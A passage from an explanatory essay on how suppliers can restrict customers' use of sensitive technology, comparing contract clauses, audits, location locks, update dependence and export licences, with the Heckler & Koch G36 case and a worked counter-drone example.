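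The argument changes if every capable supplier refuses, because companies would then be setting military policy together. Congress could pass a law compelling them to supply the product, which would at least require a public debate. Punishing one company for refusing is much harder to defend when others are willing to sell. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, many times the value of its agreement with the department. Few smaller suppliers could risk that loss, so they may accept whatever terms a government offers.

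### What a supplier can use

Each kind of control has a weakness that a determined customer can exploit.

| Lever | Does it work on a disconnected network? | Who can verify a breach? | What if the customer refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose clause | Yes, but only as a promise | The customer, or a witness who speaks up | The supplier can sue or end the contract, but the customer keeps the product |
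| Audit right | Yes, if inspectors can visit | The supplier or an outside auditor | The refusal may be a breach, but the supplier learns nothing more |
| Technical limit, such as a missing function | Yes | Anyone who can test the product | The customer has to modify it or buy another |
| Location lock | Yes, if the device can trust its position reading | The supplier, if it gets the device's log | The customer may fake the position or replace the software |
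| Update dependence | Yes, but slowly | Nobody, since it detects nothing | The old version keeps working but falls behind |
| Suspension | No, except for future deliveries | The supplier sees accounts and volumes, but often not content | The customer moves to another provider |
| Export licence | Yes, as a legal duty | The exporting government, if it inspects | The government can refuse further licences, but the product stays abroad |

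Anthropic relied on purpose clauses for a network it could not see, so it had to trust the department's word. Microsoft could suspend a service but relied on journalists to learn when to do so. A supplier can do better by combining a way to detect a breach with a way to respond to it. An audit right, for example, is much more useful if the supplier can also withhold something the customer wants.

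Governments can use export licences to back a supplier's terms. The foreign buyer usually signs a statement of who will use the goods, for what purpose, and whether the buyer may pass them on. Since 2021, EU rules have also covered some surveillance technology that is not on the list of controlled goods. If exporters learn from their own checks that a buyer intends to use it for internal repression, they must tell the authorities, who can then require a licence.

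Such a restriction failed when the German gunmaker Heckler & Koch sold thousands of G36 rifles to Mexico. The German authorities did not want the rifles to reach four states with a record of abuses, but some went to police in one of them, Guerrero, including officers in Iguala, where 43 students disappeared in 2014. In 2019 a court in Stuttgart convicted two former employees and ordered the company to give up more than three million euros. But the court held that the buyer's statements about where the rifles would go were not part of the licences. A licensing authority that wants to limit use should therefore write the limit into the licence and require inspections after delivery. Neither measure helps a supplier whose customer is its own government, as Anthropic's was.

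### An airport system in a city square

Suppose a company sells a foreign transport ministry 12 counter-drone units for its airports. Each has a radio receiver that locates drones and their pilots, and a powerful zoom camera on a ten-metre mast. During anti-government protests, the interior ministry borrows two units and parks them in a city square. Officers film people's faces and use the receivers to find journalists who are flying drones over the crowd. The country's law lets the police film demonstrations, so this extended use may be legal.

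The ministry could reply, correctly, that someone might attack the crowd with a drone. An "airports only" clause would forbid protecting the crowd as well as filming it. The contract should instead allow the ministry to detect drones anywhere, provided it tells the company about any move of the system within 72 hours, and prohibit it from recording people on the ground. It should also specify who may receive pilots' positions, and for what purpose.

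The company could then build part of the limit into the camera. If a mechanical stop keeps the camera pointing at least one degree above the horizontal, it can't film a crowd on level ground. But at a distance of one kilometre, the bottom of its view would be about 27 metres up:

$$10 + 1{,}000 \times \tan 1^\circ \approx 27 \text{ metres}$$

The camera would miss any drone below that height, and the receiver would miss it too if it sent no radio signal. Airports may find this unacceptable. The company could instead have the software blur everything except drones, which leaves no blind area but is easier for a technician to undo.

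A location lock would help protect the journalists. Each unit could store the boundaries of the airports and check its position by satellite. Outside those boundaries, it would still warn of drones but would hide the pilots' positions and stop recording video. The lock must not switch off the warnings if it loses the satellite signal, because an attacker could then disable an airport's protection with a cheap jammer.

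To detect a breach, the company could send auditors to check whether the units are where they should be. If two of the 12 are missing, auditors who check three at random have a 45% chance of noticing, and auditors who check six have a 77% chance. But with enough warning, the ministry could bring both units back before the audit. It would be better for each unit to record its position every hour in a log that the ministry can't edit without leaving traces. A unit that spent a weekend in the square would have 48 entries in the wrong place, and auditors could copy all 12 logs onto a memory stick without connecting anything to the internet.

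Suppose a newspaper publishes photographs of the units in the square, and the ministry refuses to hand over the logs. The company could stop updating the list of drone signals that the receivers recognise. If each month 3% of the drones in use were replaced by models not on the list, the units would recognise only about 69% of drones after a year. That would endanger the passengers the company wants to protect, while the officers in the square could go on filming.

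The company should therefore separate the two functions before delivery. Drone warnings would never expire, but video recording would stop after 90 days unless the ministry entered a new code, which staff could carry to an offline unit. If the company withheld the codes, the filming would end within three months, but the protests might be over by then. Monthly codes would shorten the delay but triple the paperwork, and an honest airport's video recording could stop if someone forgot to enter a code.

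A government may reject any expiring function on the grounds the Pentagon gave, that a supplier could use it to interfere in a crisis. The company can let the ministry's technicians confirm that the warnings still work after the codes expire. It can also ask its own government to make the recording limit a condition of the export licence. If the ministry still insists on full control, the company can offer units with no recording function or turn down the sale. A competitor may then sell the ministry a better camera with no limits, in which case the company will have lost the order without protecting anyone in the square.
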